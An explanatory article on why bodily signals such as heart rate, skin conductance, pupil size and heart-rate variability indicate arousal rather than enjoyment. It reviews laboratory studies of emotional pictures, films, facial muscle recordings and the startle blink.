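# Why Heart Rate, Sweat, Pupil and Wearable Signals Do Not Show Whether a Person Is Enjoying Themselves

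## Arousal, pleasure and wanting, and how the body's signals arise

The autonomic nervous system runs the heart, sweat glands, pupils and gut without deliberate control. Sensors on the skin or a camera pointed at the eye can record some of its activity, usually as heart rate, the skin's electrical conductance, pupil size, and heart-rate variability, which is the variation in time between successive heartbeats. Psychologists have used these signals as evidence about mental states since the late 1950s, and watches and rings now collect several of them all day. All four respond to how stirred up a person is, but they are much less informative about whether the person is enjoying the experience.

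In an invented example, a smoker with a resting pulse of 68 beats per minute wears such a watch, and on one day it records a pulse of 95 three times. At noon, a van runs a red light and misses her bicycle by a metre. In the afternoon, at the end of a long train journey, she stands at the doors with an unlit cigarette in her hand. In the evening, she kisses someone for the first time. If asked, she would say that the van terrified her, that the wait at the doors was uncomfortable and she could think only of the cigarette, and that she loved the kiss, but the watch recorded the same pulse each time.

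### Valence and arousal

In psychology, valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is, and arousal is how activated it is, from drowsy to frantic. Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, argued that every word for a feeling can be placed on a circle defined by these two dimensions, with pleasure at 0 degrees, arousal at 90, displeasure at 180 and sleepiness at 270. Most psychologists of the time instead treated feelings such as sadness, anxiety and elation as six to twelve independent scales.

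To test the idea, he asked 36 students to sort 28 words into eight categories, such as excitement, distress and contentment. A scaling method then turned the sorting into an angle for each word. The table below gives the angles for eight everyday states. The last two columns give valence (the cosine of the angle) and arousal (the sine), each on a scale from −1 to 1, assuming that every word lies exactly on the circle.

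| State | Angle | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 7.8° | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Excited | 48.6° | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Tense | 92.8° | −0.05 | 1.00 |
| Alarmed | 96.5° | −0.11 | 0.99 |
| Miserable | 188.7° | −0.99 | −0.15 |
| Sad | 207.5° | −0.89 | −0.46 |
| Tired | 267.7° | −0.04 | −1.00 |
| Calm | 316.2° | 0.72 | −0.69 |

Excitement and calm are about equally pleasant but differ widely in arousal. Even a perfectly accurate arousal sensor would give a higher reading for alarm than for excitement, and a lower reading for calm than for sadness or misery.

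The angles reflect what words mean to undergraduates, so Russell also asked 343 students how they had felt so far that day. Their answers fell into much the same circle, and two dimensions accounted for 45.8 per cent of the variance. The students' scores for pleasure and arousal, which came from their own ratings rather than from sensors, correlated at 0.36, so the more activated students tended to feel somewhat better. Arousal was therefore only weak evidence of pleasure in that group, since a correlation of that size leaves about 87 per cent of the variation in pleasure unexplained.

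A later version of the circle turns the axes by 45 degrees and names one of them "positive affect". As *There is no happiness in positive affect* explains, that axis runs from excited to sluggish, so it mixes pleasantness with energy. Calm lies almost exactly at right angles to it and would score about zero. A bodily signal that rises with "positive affect" may therefore be tracking energy rather than pleasantness.

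### Wanting and liking

The kiss belongs near excited on Russell's circle and the van near alarmed. The wait for the cigarette would fall somewhere around tense, but that position leaves out its most important feature, the pull towards the cigarette. Robinson and Berridge (2024) review the research on that pull in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*. In their account, wanting is the motivation to pursue something, and it is strongest when the person or animal meets a cue for that thing. Liking is the pleasure of having it. They put "wanting" in quotation marks when they mean the underlying brain process, because that process can drive behaviour without any conscious desire. Craving is the intense form of wanting that a person consciously feels.

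Rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so experimenters can judge whether a rat likes a solution by putting it in the rat's mouth and scoring the reaction. Researchers used a neurotoxin to remove 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine from rats' striatum, a region deep in the brain that is central to reward. The rats no longer ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but they still showed the normal signs of liking sugar solution when researchers put it in their mouths. Most scientists at the time believed that dopamine produced pleasure, and Robinson and Berridge say they did too.

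Wanting can occur where there is nothing to like. In one experiment, researchers stimulated part of the amygdala in rats when the animals encountered a rod that gave mildly painful shocks. Untreated rats avoid such a rod after a touch or two, but the stimulated rats kept returning to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it.

Wanting and liking are usually less sharply separated in people. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. When researchers blocked dopamine receptors in volunteers or reduced dopamine release through diet, the volunteers wanted less of a food or drug but rated it as pleasant as before.

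That last finding appears in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, which disputes how far the separation goes. The paper argues that wanting normally depends on the reward value of the thing wanted, and that the two separate mainly when drugs or disease interfere with dopamine. Much of the evidence for the separation does come from lesions, brain stimulation and addiction, so the objection is reasonable for everyday life, when people mostly want what they like. It matters less for the smoker at the train doors, because her pulse had gone up before the first puff, so the pleasure of smoking cannot have raised it.

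### Where the four signals come from

Mendes stresses in *Emotion and the Autonomic Nervous System* that the main functions of the systems behind these signals have little, if anything, to do with emotion. The autonomic nervous system has two branches. The sympathetic branch mobilises the body, chiefly by sending oxygenated blood to the muscles and brain, and the parasympathetic branch broadly calms it. Both can be active at once, both can become less active, or one can change alone.

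**Heart rate.** The heart's pacemaker cells fire on their own, and nerves adjust how fast they do so. Sympathetic fibres release noradrenaline onto them, which speeds up the heart. The vagus nerve, the main parasympathetic route, releases acetylcholine, which slows it. A rise from 68 to 95 beats per minute may therefore come from more sympathetic drive, less vagal drive, or both, and an observer cannot tell which from the rate alone. According to *Measuring the Autonomic Nervous System as a window into the mind* (Ishikawa, 2023), a rise appears within two or three seconds of an event. Hard exercise produces the largest rises. Standing up also raises the rate because blood sinks into the legs, and heat raises it because the body sends more blood to the skin to cool itself.

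**Skin conductance.** Sweat glands are controlled only by the sympathetic branch. When its fibres release acetylcholine, the gland ducts fill with salty fluid, and a small current passes more easily between two electrodes on the skin. Researchers distinguish the slowly changing level from the brief response to a particular event, which can peak within two seconds and then fades slowly. Older experiments left 20 to 60 seconds between events so that one response could fade before the next, but newer statistical methods can separate responses three seconds apart. Because the glands have a single nerve supply, skin conductance is a clean index of sympathetic activity, but that activity has many causes. Sweat mainly cools the body, so a warm room or a flight of stairs raises the reading, and a sudden deep breath can set off a response without any particular feeling.

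**Pupil size.** Two muscles in the iris set the size of the pupil. A ring-shaped sphincter narrows it in response to parasympathetic signals, which travel from the midbrain along the third cranial nerve. A dilator muscle widens it in response to sympathetic signals, which travel down to the spinal cord and back up through a cluster of nerve cells in the neck. According to *A Review of the Use of Gaze and Pupil Metrics*, the locus coeruleus, a small brainstem nucleus involved in alertness, both drives the widening pathway and inhibits the narrowing one.

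*Pupillometry* (Mathôt, 2018) describes three kinds of pupil response: narrowing to brightness, narrowing when the eyes focus on something near, and widening with arousal and mental effort. *Binaural Fusion and Listening Effort in Children Who Use Bilateral Cochlear Implants* reports that the pupil can widen by as much as 20 per cent within a second or two on demanding tasks. The effect of arousal also depends on how bright the scene is, as *Arousal-based pupil modulation is dictated by luminance* reports. Inferring enjoyment from a viewer's pupils during a film would therefore require accounting for each change in screen brightness and for how hard the plot was to follow.

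**Heart-rate variability.** A healthy heart does not tick like a metronome. Shaffer and Ginsberg (2017), in *An Overview of Heart Rate Variability Metrics and Norms*, define heart-rate variability, or HRV, as the changes in the time intervals between consecutive beats. A common way to put a number on it is the root mean square of successive differences, or RMSSD. For N intervals, RR₁ to RR_N, in milliseconds:

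RMSSD = √[ Σ (RRₖ₊₁ − RRₖ)² ÷ (N − 1) ], with the sum running from k = 1 to N − 1

Suppose the intervals between one person's heartbeats are 800, 850, 790, 840 and 820 ms. The four successive differences are +50, −60, +50 and −20. Their squares are 2,500, 3,600, 2,500 and 400, which add up to 9,000. Dividing by four gives 2,250, and the square root, about 47 ms, is the RMSSD. If a second person's intervals are 815, 825, 820, 822 and 818 ms, the RMSSD is only about 6 ms. Both people have a mean interval of 820 ms, a pulse of 73, but their heart rate variability is very different. This example uses five intervals only to show the arithmetic; *The effectiveness of time domain and nonlinear heart rate variability metrics* cites evidence that a 30-second recording is enough for RMSSD.

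Researchers use RMSSD as an index of vagal activity because the vagus can alter the timing of the next heartbeat, while sympathetic effects take several seconds to build up. Much of the beat-to-beat change comes from breathing, since the heart speeds up on the in-breath and slows on the out-breath. Slow, deep breathing therefore changes RMSSD whatever the person feels. Concentration also changes it, and Mendes notes that cognitive researchers use a fall in HRV as a sign of attention and mental effort.

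Exercise lowers HRV, and caffeine can slow its return. *Involvement of Cardiorespiratory Capacity on the Acute Effects of Caffeine* describes an experiment in which less fit volunteers regained vagal control of the heart 5 to 10 minutes after exercise on a placebo, but 15 to 20 minutes after exercise on caffeine. Alcohol in the evening reduces vagal HRV that night, according to *Interpreting heart rate variability in clinical context*, so a low reading the next morning may reflect the previous evening's drinking. Age, sex and many illnesses also influence HRV, according to the review *factors influencing heart rate variability* (Sammito, Thielmann and Böckelmann, 2024).

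### Sensitive and unspecific

Mendes assesses bodily measures by their sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is how reliably a measure changes with emotional state, even when the emotional change is slight. Specificity is how few mental states can change the measure. Skin conductance is highly sensitive because very slight emotions change it, but it is unspecific because anger and enthusiasm both raise it. Blood pressure is less sensitive and changes only when the feeling is fairly intense. For heart rate and skin conductance together, she lists fear, amusement, anger, sadness and disgust as causes, as well as effort, acute stress, attention, mind-wandering and rumination.

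A person's pulse can rise during most of her excited enjoyment and still be a poor sign that she is enjoying herself, as a made-up example shows. Suppose she has 60 minutes of excited enjoyment in a waking day of 960 minutes, and her pulse is up for 54 of them, a sensitivity of 90 per cent. Suppose stairs, deadlines, coffee and quarrels also raise it for a fifth of the other 900 minutes, or 180 minutes. Her pulse is then up for 234 minutes, and only 54 of them, or 23 per cent, are minutes of excited enjoyment. A better sensor would not help, because her pulse really does rise in the other 180 minutes. An evening of quiet contentment would not be detected at all, because it would not raise her pulse.

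Context can help show whether a bodily response is pleasant or unpleasant. If a person's skin conductance rises while she waits for an electric shock in a laboratory, happiness is an unlikely explanation. Mendes points out that narrowing the situation in this way improves specificity. But here the experimenter already knows that the situation is unpleasant, and the measurement adds only information about how strongly the person is reacting.

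Some researchers hope that combining several signals will identify emotions that a single signal cannot, but the evidence is divided. Mendes cites a review of 134 studies that found considerable specificity in bodily responses once researchers looked at subtypes of each emotion. She also cites a meta-analysis of more than 300 articles that found no consistent bodily signature for any emotion, and patterns that varied more with the experimental situation than with the feeling. The second result suggests that an emotion detector built in one setting may not work in another.

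Of the four signals, HRV is the most likely to reflect valence. Mendes reports that negative emotions tend to lower it and that positive ones, such as compassion, may raise it, but she also describes exceptions. In one of her own experiments, people who watched videos of painful injuries reported disgust, and their HRV rose. In another study, students took a test that the researchers presented as a measure of intellect, and HRV fell both in those threatened by a stereotype about their group and in those who were not. Larger drops went with worse results among the threatened students and with better results among the others, though the link in the second group was not statistically significant. The drop seems to have reflected distress in the first group and effort in the second.

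### What a measure of enjoyment would have to do

A signal that measured enjoyment would have to distinguish states that are equally arousing but differ in pleasantness, so it would read higher during a kiss than during a fright, even if the pulse was 95 both times. It would have to rise in calm pleasure as well as in excitement. Stairs, coffee, bright light and mental arithmetic would have to have no effect on it, or someone would have to record them and correct for them. It would have to track liking rather than wanting, so a smoker's reading would rise with her enjoyment as she inhaled, but not while she waited to smoke. It would also have to work across people. Mendes cites experiments in which younger adults sometimes showed sympathetic nervous system increases twice as large as those of older adults for the same emotions, so a single threshold for everyone would mostly sort people by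 age.

Testing whether a bodily signal shows enjoyment requires an independent report of the feeling, which in practice means asking the person. Self-report remains the best measure of pleasantness, but asking can change the signals being tested. In an experiment by Kassam and Mendes, angry volunteers who rated their emotions during a task showed more constriction of the blood vessels, while those who gave no ratings showed a stronger response from the heart itself.

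Heart rate, skin conductance, pupil size and HRV do not meet these demands, but people use them anyway because they are cheap, continuous and hard to fake. Used this way, each signal is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about. A proxy can be harmless while nobody acts on it, but it causes trouble when used by an optimizer, meaning any person, company or program that searches for the option that scores highest on a measure. The optimizer might be a wearer who chooses her weekends by her watch, or an app that picks the next video by its effect on her pulse. An optimizer of heart rate would score the van, the cigarette and the kiss equally, because heart rate is 95 beats per minute in all three cases, and the cigarette is the easiest to supply again the next day.

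## Pleasant and unpleasant pictures: the laboratory test of pupil, sweat and heart rate

Researchers can test whether a bodily signal reflects pleasantness by comparing people's readings when they are shown pleasant and unpleasant things that are equally arousing. In the 1960s the psychologist Eckhard Hess argued that pupils widen at pleasant sights and narrow at unpleasant ones. If he had been right, a camera could have measured pleasure by recording pupil size.

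### Hess and Polt's pupils

Hess and Polt published their first experiment in *Science* in 1960. Four men and two women looked at pictures of a baby, a mother with a baby, a partly naked man, a partly naked woman and a landscape. According to *Replicating five pupillometry studies of Eckhard Hess* (de Winter, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2021), the picture of the woman increased the men's pupil area by 18 per cent and the women's by 5 per cent. The women's pupils grew by 20 per cent for the man and 25 per cent for the mother and baby, compared with 7 and 5 per cent for the men's. Hess and Polt concluded that the two sexes found different pictures interesting. None of the five pictures was plainly unpleasant, so the experiment was poor evidence that unpleasant sights make pupils narrow. The idea still reached a wide public, partly through *Attitude and Pupil Size*, a 1965 article in *Scientific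 American*.

Critics pointed out that Hess and Polt studied only six people and reported no statistical tests. They also worried about light, which changes the pupil far more than feelings do. Janisse gave the example of a picture of a white man in dark trousers. A viewer who looks at the trousers will have wider pupils than one who looks at the face, so a man and a woman could respond in opposite ways just because they looked at different places. Loewenfeld argued that there was no physiological evidence that an unpleasant sight, or any stimulus other than light, makes the pupil narrow.

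De Winter's team rebuilt Hess's projector and found that it left the screen dark for a second between slides. Viewers' pupils widened in the dark and then narrowed sharply when the next slide appeared. The team repeated the experiment on a computer screen with 182 students and ten photographs on Hess's five themes, all with the same average brightness. Men and women differed significantly on only two of the ten photographs, and one of those differences was the opposite of what Hess had found. Pupils mostly narrowed, whatever the picture showed. The darkness of the spot where people first looked correlated at 0.89 with the change in pupil size one second later.

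Line drawings largely avoid the brightness problem, so the researchers showed some to another 147 students. Drawings of naked men and women widened the pupils of both sexes by about 5 to 6 per cent in diameter, while babies, mothers and landscapes changed them by less than 1 per cent. In a separate test, arousing words widened pupils more than unarousing ones. The arousing words included "party" and "flirt" as well as "demon" and "sadist". Mental arithmetic had a larger effect than the nudes, widening the first group's pupils by about 10 per cent when they worked out multiplications such as 16 × 23.

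### Ninety-six matched photographs

In *The pupil as a measure of emotional arousal and autonomic activation*, Bradley, Miccoli and colleagues (2008) ran the comparison needed to test Hess's claim. They recorded pupil size, skin conductance and heart rate in 27 students aged 18 to 22 while the students looked at 96 photographs of people. The photographs came from the International Affective Picture System, a library of pictures that many people have rated for pleasure and arousal. A third were pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. The pleasant and unpleasant sets had similar arousal ratings. The researchers converted every picture to greyscale and adjusted the sets to match in average brightness and spread of brightness.

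Each picture stayed on the screen for six seconds, after two seconds of a plain grey image that kept the light level steady. The researchers measured each response as the change from the last second before the picture appeared. The pupil first narrowed in response to the light, most strongly between 0.6 and 1.6 seconds, and it narrowed more for brighter pictures. This reflex was the same size for all three sets of pictures, so the matching had worked. From about two seconds until the picture disappeared, pupils were wider for emotional pictures than for neutral ones. The researchers averaged the pupil response from two to six seconds.

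The F values in the table compare each emotional set with the neutral set. F is the size of a difference relative to the noise, and with 27 people a value above about 4.2 is significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

| | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated pleasure | 7.0 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| Rated arousal | 5.5 | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| Pupil | wider (F = 7.21) | – | wider (F = 15.39) |
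| Skin conductance | higher (F = 3.69) | – | higher (F = 6.79) |
| Heart rate, beats per minute | −0.87 | −0.81 | −1.76 |

Pupils did not differ significantly between pleasant and unpleasant pictures (F = 3.04, p = 0.09). They were slightly wider for the unpleasant ones, the opposite of what Hess predicted, but those pictures were also rated slightly more arousing. The skin conductance result for pleasant pictures is the weakest in the table and was significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction.

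Bradley and colleagues then split the pleasant and unpleasant sets into more and less arousing halves. The more arousing pictures raised pupil and sweat responses well above the neutral level, and did so equally whether they were pleasant or unpleasant (F below 1 for both signals). The less arousing pleasant pictures had no more effect on either signal than neutral pictures did, so a viewer who enjoyed a mild, pleasant picture would have produced the same readings as one looking at a neutral picture.

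The experiment also examined which branch of the nervous system widens the pupil during emotion. Across the 96 pictures, those that raised skin conductance more also widened the pupil more, while changes in heart rate were unrelated to pupil size. Sweat glands have only sympathetic nerves, so this pattern suggests that sympathetic activity widened the pupils. Brightness still predicted pupil size much more strongly than skin conductance did (F = 65 against 10.7), even though the researchers had matched the sets of pictures for brightness.

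Matching the pictures for arousal matters just as much. In 1973 Libby, Lacey and Lacey found larger pupil responses to unpleasant pictures, and larger responses went with slower heart rates. Bradley and colleagues suspected that many of the earlier study's pleasant pictures, which included a locomotive wheel and a piece of sandstone shaped like a nude, were too dull. When Bradley's team dropped the pleasant pictures from their own data, the correlation between heart rate and pupil size was −0.33, close to the −0.35 Libby's team had reported.

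Later work has the same problem. *As Far as the Eye Can See* reports wider pupils for unpleasant pictures and sounds than for pleasant ones, but the unpleasant ones were also rated more arousing, which the researchers acknowledge may explain the difference. Snowden, O'Farrell and colleagues (2016), in *The pupil's response to affective pictures*, found wider pupils after fearful images than after neutral ones, even when the images appeared for only a tenth of a second and even after many repetitions. This is good evidence that the response is robust, but the comparison included no pleasant images, so it cannot separate fear from excitement.

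### How much the heart-rate difference is worth

Heart rate was the one signal in Bradley's experiment that separated pleasant from unpleasant pictures. Hearts slowed slightly for every kind of picture and most for unpleasant ones, especially the arousing ones. Bradley and colleagues cite drug studies of frightened animals, which suggest that this kind of slowing comes mainly from the parasympathetic branch.

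Heart rate differed by 0.89 beats per minute between pleasant and unpleasant pictures. The smoker in the earlier example has a resting pulse of 68, so each heartbeat lasts about 882 milliseconds. A drop of 0.89 would make each beat about 12 milliseconds longer. In the worked example of heart-rate variability, one person's successive beats typically differed by 47 milliseconds, about four times as much, while nothing in particular was happening.

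The experiment could detect such a small difference because it averaged over 864 viewings of each kind of picture, 32 by each of 27 students. The F value for unpleasant against pleasant pictures was 11.62, which implies that the difference varied between students with a standard deviation of about 1.4 beats per minute. If those differences followed a bell curve, roughly a quarter of the students would have shown no extra slowing for unpleasant pictures, even averaged over 32 pictures of each kind. The effect is real for the group, but a single reading from one person would be almost useless as a sign of pleasure.

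The students also sat still in a recliner in a dim, quiet room, and the computer logged when each picture appeared. But a person wearing a watch stands up, climbs stairs and talks, and the watch cannot detect when something pleasant or unpleasant began. Kreibig (2010), in *Autonomic nervous system activity in emotion*, adds that once a person starts to act on an emotion, the body's activity mainly supports the action.

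Other experiments with pictures have found different effects on heart rate. In *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, the usual pattern is that heart rate follows valence, while skin conductance and pupil size follow arousal. *A Systematic Review of International Affective Picture System (IAPS) around the World* describes a study by Ribeiro and colleagues that fits this pattern, in which the heart slowed further only after unpleasant pictures. It also describes a study by McManis and colleagues in which the content of the pictures made no difference to adults' heart rates. *Orienting and Emotional Perception* describes more slowing for emotional pictures in general than for neutral ones, which would make heart rate a signal of arousal.

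### Films, sounds and imagined scenes

Photographs are a weak and rather passive way to cause emotion, but the pupil results largely hold for sounds too. Bradley and colleagues cite an experiment by Partala, Jokiniemi and Surakka in which emotional sounds widened listeners' pupils more than neutral sounds did. *Background luminance effects on pupil size associated with emotion and saccade preparation* describes another, in which the researchers sorted each listener's trials by the listener's own ratings of arousal. Against a dark background, the pupil response averaged 0.404 mm for the sounds that a listener found least arousing and 0.459 mm for the most arousing. Against a bright background, the figures were 0.262 and 0.334 mm. The response was larger for the most arousing sounds on both backgrounds, but the least arousing sounds on a dark background still produced a larger response than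 the most arousing ones on a bright background.

Heart rate is much less consistent. Kreibig's review of 134 studies, which Mendes cites, covers emotions caused by films, music, memories, imagined scenes and real events. It shows that the same kind of feeling can speed up or slow the heart, depending on what the person is doing.

| Feeling | Heart rate usually rose | Heart rate fell |
|---|---|---|
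| Appetite or sexual arousal | while imagining the scene | while looking at pictures or films |
| Happiness | while remembering a happy event | in some picture and film studies |
| Anger | while someone harassed the volunteer | while looking at angry faces |
| Anxiety | while waiting for a shock or a speech | while looking at sharks, knives and the like |
| Sadness | in people who cried at a film | in people who did not cry at it |

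In the right-hand column, people were mostly sitting and watching. Their hearts slowed when they looked at an erotic picture, a shark or an angry face, and in one study during a film of a figure skater winning an Olympic gold medal. In the left-hand column, people were imagining, remembering, preparing or crying, and their hearts sped up for both pleasant and unpleasant feelings. A faster pulse is therefore a better sign of active involvement than of enjoyment. Kreibig suggests that the angry faces may have caused fear rather than anger, so that row may compare two different emotions.

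Kreibig's review also covers heart-rate variability (HRV), which Bradley's experiment did not measure. HRV rose in amusement and joy but fell in happiness, although all three are pleasant. It generally fell in anxiety but rose in disgust at contamination. Kreibig concludes that the parasympathetic branch may play a role in both pleasant and unpleasant emotions. A high HRV reading during a film could therefore come from a funny scene or a disgusting one.

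Feelings can also change while the signals stay the same. Kreibig describes experiments in which researchers used films, music, memories or smells to shift people's moods for eight to ten minutes without telling them the purpose. Volunteers felt better or worse, but their heart rate, blood pressure and skin conductance stayed at their starting levels. Kreibig distinguishes these diffuse moods from emotions, which are reactions to a particular event. Emotions may still be linked to changes in the body, but these signals are little help in measuring a pleasant mood.

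### The dispute over bodily signatures

A combination of signals could directly reveal joy or amusement only if each emotion had its own bodily pattern. Psychologists have argued for a century about whether such patterns exist.

Kreibig bases her finding of considerable specificity on contrasts between emotions and between their subtypes. Resistance in the blood vessels rose in anger and fell in fear, although both are unpleasant and arousing. Heart rate rose in disgust at contamination and fell in disgust at injuries. She blames many of the apparent contradictions in earlier research on loose labels, such as calling amusement, pride and contentment all "happiness". She also thinks researchers rely too much on convenient measures such as heart rate, and recommends measures that each reflect only one branch of the nervous system.

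Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, reached the opposite conclusion by pooling the results of 202 laboratory studies in a meta-analysis. They collected 739 measurements of change from a resting baseline for anger, fear, disgust, sadness, happiness and neutral conditions. Nearly 60 per cent of the bodily measures rose on average across the emotions, but the pattern of changes did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another.

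Results for the same emotion also varied widely between studies. In 54 per cent of the averages, at least 30 per cent of the variability reflected real differences between results rather than chance. The method used to cause the emotion, such as films or imagined scenes, explained little of this variation. Siegel and colleagues argue that the variation is part of what emotions are. A person may shout, cry or freeze in anger, and each action needs a different response from the heart and lungs. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a senior researcher on the project, explains in *Variation is the norm* that bodily responses are therefore not random, even though they differ between occasions of the same emotion.

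Siegel and colleagues object that Kreibig recorded only the direction that most studies reported, so a study of ten people counted as much as a study of a hundred. Kreibig acknowledges that her review is qualitative and does not weight studies by size. Siegel and colleagues also ask whether a subtype with its own bodily pattern is still the same emotion. In Kreibig's favour, pooling all studies of sadness would mix people who cried with people who did not, and their opposite heart responses would partly cancel out. Robert Levenson, who defends bodily signatures, has argued that emotions caused in laboratories may be too weak to produce the clear patterns that should appear in real life. Siegel and colleagues reply that explaining away every negative result like this makes the theory very hard to disprove. They also admit that few experiments vary the situation systematically, so they could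 not test their own explanation directly.

A later experiment gives the defenders some support. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* describes a search for recurring bodily states in healthy older adults while they watched short films designed to cause five emotions. The states appeared more often during some films than others. Everyone saw the films in the same order, though, so fatigue or the order itself could have caused the difference.

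Neither review settles whether the body responds differently to pleasant and unpleasant states. Kreibig left out studies that compared only pleasant with unpleasant conditions. Siegel and colleagues had 535 measurements for the four unpleasant emotions and only 99 for happiness, the one pleasant emotion with enough data. They had 244 measurements of heart rate, 36 of HRV and none of pupil size. An earlier meta-analysis by Cacioppo and colleagues found that unpleasant emotions caused stronger bodily responses than pleasant ones. If so, a strong response would still be only weak evidence of displeasure. Kreibig points out that this meta-analysis had the same imbalance, comparing one pleasant emotion with five unpleasant ones.

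Even if Kreibig is right, a wearable device is unlikely to be able to detect enjoyment. Her distinctions depend on breathing patterns, blood-vessel resistance and the timing of the heart's contractions, and on knowing whether the person is watching a scene or imagining it. A watch that records pulse and skin conductance would lack most of this information. Siegel and colleagues deliberately left out brow and cheek muscle activity because researchers generally regard it as a sign of pleasantness or unpleasantness rather than of a particular emotion.

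## Brow, cheek and startle blink: measures that do respond to pleasantness

The brow muscles, the cheek muscles and the startle blink (the reflex blink to a sudden noise) often respond in opposite ways to pleasant and unpleasant events. These measures come closer to showing enjoyment than pulse, sweat or pupil size do, but they work best in a laboratory and with strong feelings.

### Recording the face muscles

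Facial electromyography (facial EMG) records the electrical activity of muscles in the face. Most researchers record the corrugator supercilii, which draws the eyebrows together in a frown, and the zygomaticus major, which pulls the corners of the mouth up in a smile. Muscle fibres produce small electrical pulses when a nerve signal reaches them. Two electrodes on the skin above the muscle pick up the combined voltage, and a third electrode elsewhere provides a reference. Muscles keep some tension even at rest, so researchers compare each reading with one from just before the event. The method detects contractions too slight for an observer to see.

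Larsen, Norris and Cacioppo (2003), in *Effects of positive and negative affect on electromyographic activity*, recorded brow and cheek muscle activity while 68 women saw or heard emotional pictures, sounds and words. The women also reported their positive and negative reactions. Pleasantness had a stronger linear effect on the brow than on the cheek. Positive feelings lowered brow activity and negative feelings raised it, but they did not have opposite effects on the cheek.

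The invented figures below show why the shape of the relationship matters. They give muscle activity as a multiple of its resting level.

| What the person sees | Brow | Cheek |
|---|---|---|
| Very unpleasant | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Mildly unpleasant | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Neutral | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mildly pleasant | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Very pleasant | 0.7 | 1.8 |

Each brow reading in the table fits only one kind of picture, but a cheek reading of 1.3 could come from a very unpleasant picture or a fairly pleasant one. The example's rise at the unpleasant end has support in research. Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues (2020) note in *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption* that very negative material can also activate the cheek.

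Cheek activity is also a poor measure of milder pleasures. In 1993 the psychologist Scott Vrana asked volunteers to imagine scenes of joy, pleasure, anger and disgust. Brow activity was lower during joy and pleasure than during anger and disgust, but cheek activity was higher during joy than during the other three, including pleasure. Brow activity is ambiguous too, because people also frown when they concentrate or walk into bright sunlight.

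### How the startle method works

A sudden loud noise makes people blink, and they tend to blink harder in an unpleasant state than in a pleasant one. Vrana, Spence and Lang showed this with emotional photographs in 1988. The textbook chapter *Physiological Measures of Emotion* lists mutilations, snakes and spiders as typical unpleasant pictures, and erotica, food and children as typical pleasant ones. Lissek (2004) stresses that the difference appears even when the two sets are equally arousing. Pupil size and skin conductance did not distinguish pleasant from unpleasant pictures in Bradley's version of that comparison.

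Bos, Jentgens and colleagues (2013), in *Psychophysiological Response Patterns to Affective Film Stimuli*, used the method with 35 students and recorded skin conductance and heart rate at the same time. Their procedure shows how it works:

1. The researchers attach two electrodes below the right eye, over the ring of muscle that closes the eyelids.
2. The student hears ten bursts of noise through headphones, so that the reflex can settle.
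3. The student watches a film clip lasting about a minute. A burst of white noise at 104 decibels, 40 milliseconds long, sounds about 19 seconds in and again near the climax.
4. A computer finds the first peak in the muscle's activity between 20 and 200 milliseconds after each burst. The height of that peak is the strength of the blink.
5. The researchers rescale the blinks to each student's own average and compare the unpleasant, neutral and pleasant clips.

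The rescaling uses the formula T = 50 + 10z, where z is how many standard deviations a blink lies above or below the student's average. Suppose one student's blinks measure 60, 50 and 40 microvolts during a frightening, a neutral and a pleasant clip, while another's measure 12, 10 and 8. The averages are 50 and 10, and the standard deviations are 10 and 2, so both students score 60, 50 and 40. This removes differences in how hard people blink, but each score then shows only how a blink compares with the same student's other blinks. A student who disliked all three clips, but disliked the third least, could get the same scores as a student who loved the third.

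The frightening clips included scenes from *Cujo* and *The Silence of the Lambs*. The pleasant ones were erotic scenes and Dutch sporting events, and the students rated the sport as the most pleasant. Blink strength distinguished the negative, neutral and positive clips, but skin conductance and heart rate did not.

A single burst of noise can produce one response that follows pleasantness and another that mainly follows arousal. In *Probe P3 and blinks*, Schupp, Cuthbert and colleagues (1997) measured people's blinks and their P3, an electrical brain response, while they looked at pictures. Blinks were larger during unpleasant pictures than pleasant ones, but the P3 shrank during emotional pictures of either kind.

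*In the face of anger* sets out the usual explanation, that the blink is a defensive reflex. It should grow when the brain's system for avoiding harm is active, and shrink when the system for approaching good things is active. That theory is about motivation, so a small blink could mean that a person is drawn to something rather than enjoying it. Erotic pictures, a standard choice of pleasant material, probably cause both desire and pleasure, so they cannot show which of the two weakens the blink.

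### Strong feelings and attentive listeners

Blink strength separates pleasant from unpleasant material mainly when the material is arousing. In *Effects of Picture Size Reduction and Blurring on Emotional Engagement*, blinks were smallest during pictures of erotic couples and largest during pictures of threat and mutilation, and did not differ significantly among the other kinds of picture. *In the face of anger* describes an experiment in which 52 people looked at faces showing varying degrees of anger. Only the angriest faces strengthened the blink.

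The effect may even reverse with moderately arousing pictures. In *Startle Response Probability and Amplitude may be Independently Modulated*, Wilke reports that pleasant pictures of this kind produced larger blinks than unpleasant ones. The study appeared in a student journal and deserves less weight than the others, but it is a reason for caution in applying the method to mild pleasures, since the blink might not distinguish a pleasant afternoon in a garden from a dull one.

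Attention also changes the blink. In *Startle Reflex Modification*, Haerich made two groups blink with air puffs and noise bursts, and described the air puff so that it had a negative meaning for only one group. In the neutral group, blinks were larger when people attended to the sense that received the stimulus. In the other group, blinks were larger overall, and attention affected the size of that increase. Experiments disagree about whether pleasant and unpleasant pictures still affect the blink when the noise is part of a task. The effect remained in one experiment, but disappeared in another when the noise mattered for the task or was a cue to move.

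A person's background mood adds to the effect that a picture has on her startle blink. Bublatzky, Guerra and colleagues (2013), in *Additive Effects of Threat-of-Shock and Picture Valence on Startle Reflex Modulation*, showed people a continuous stream of pictures in frames whose colour indicated whether they might receive an electric shock. The threat strengthened blinks during every kind of picture, but blinks still varied with how pleasant the picture was. A blink of a given size could therefore come from a pleasant picture in an anxious moment or an unpleasant one in a safe moment.

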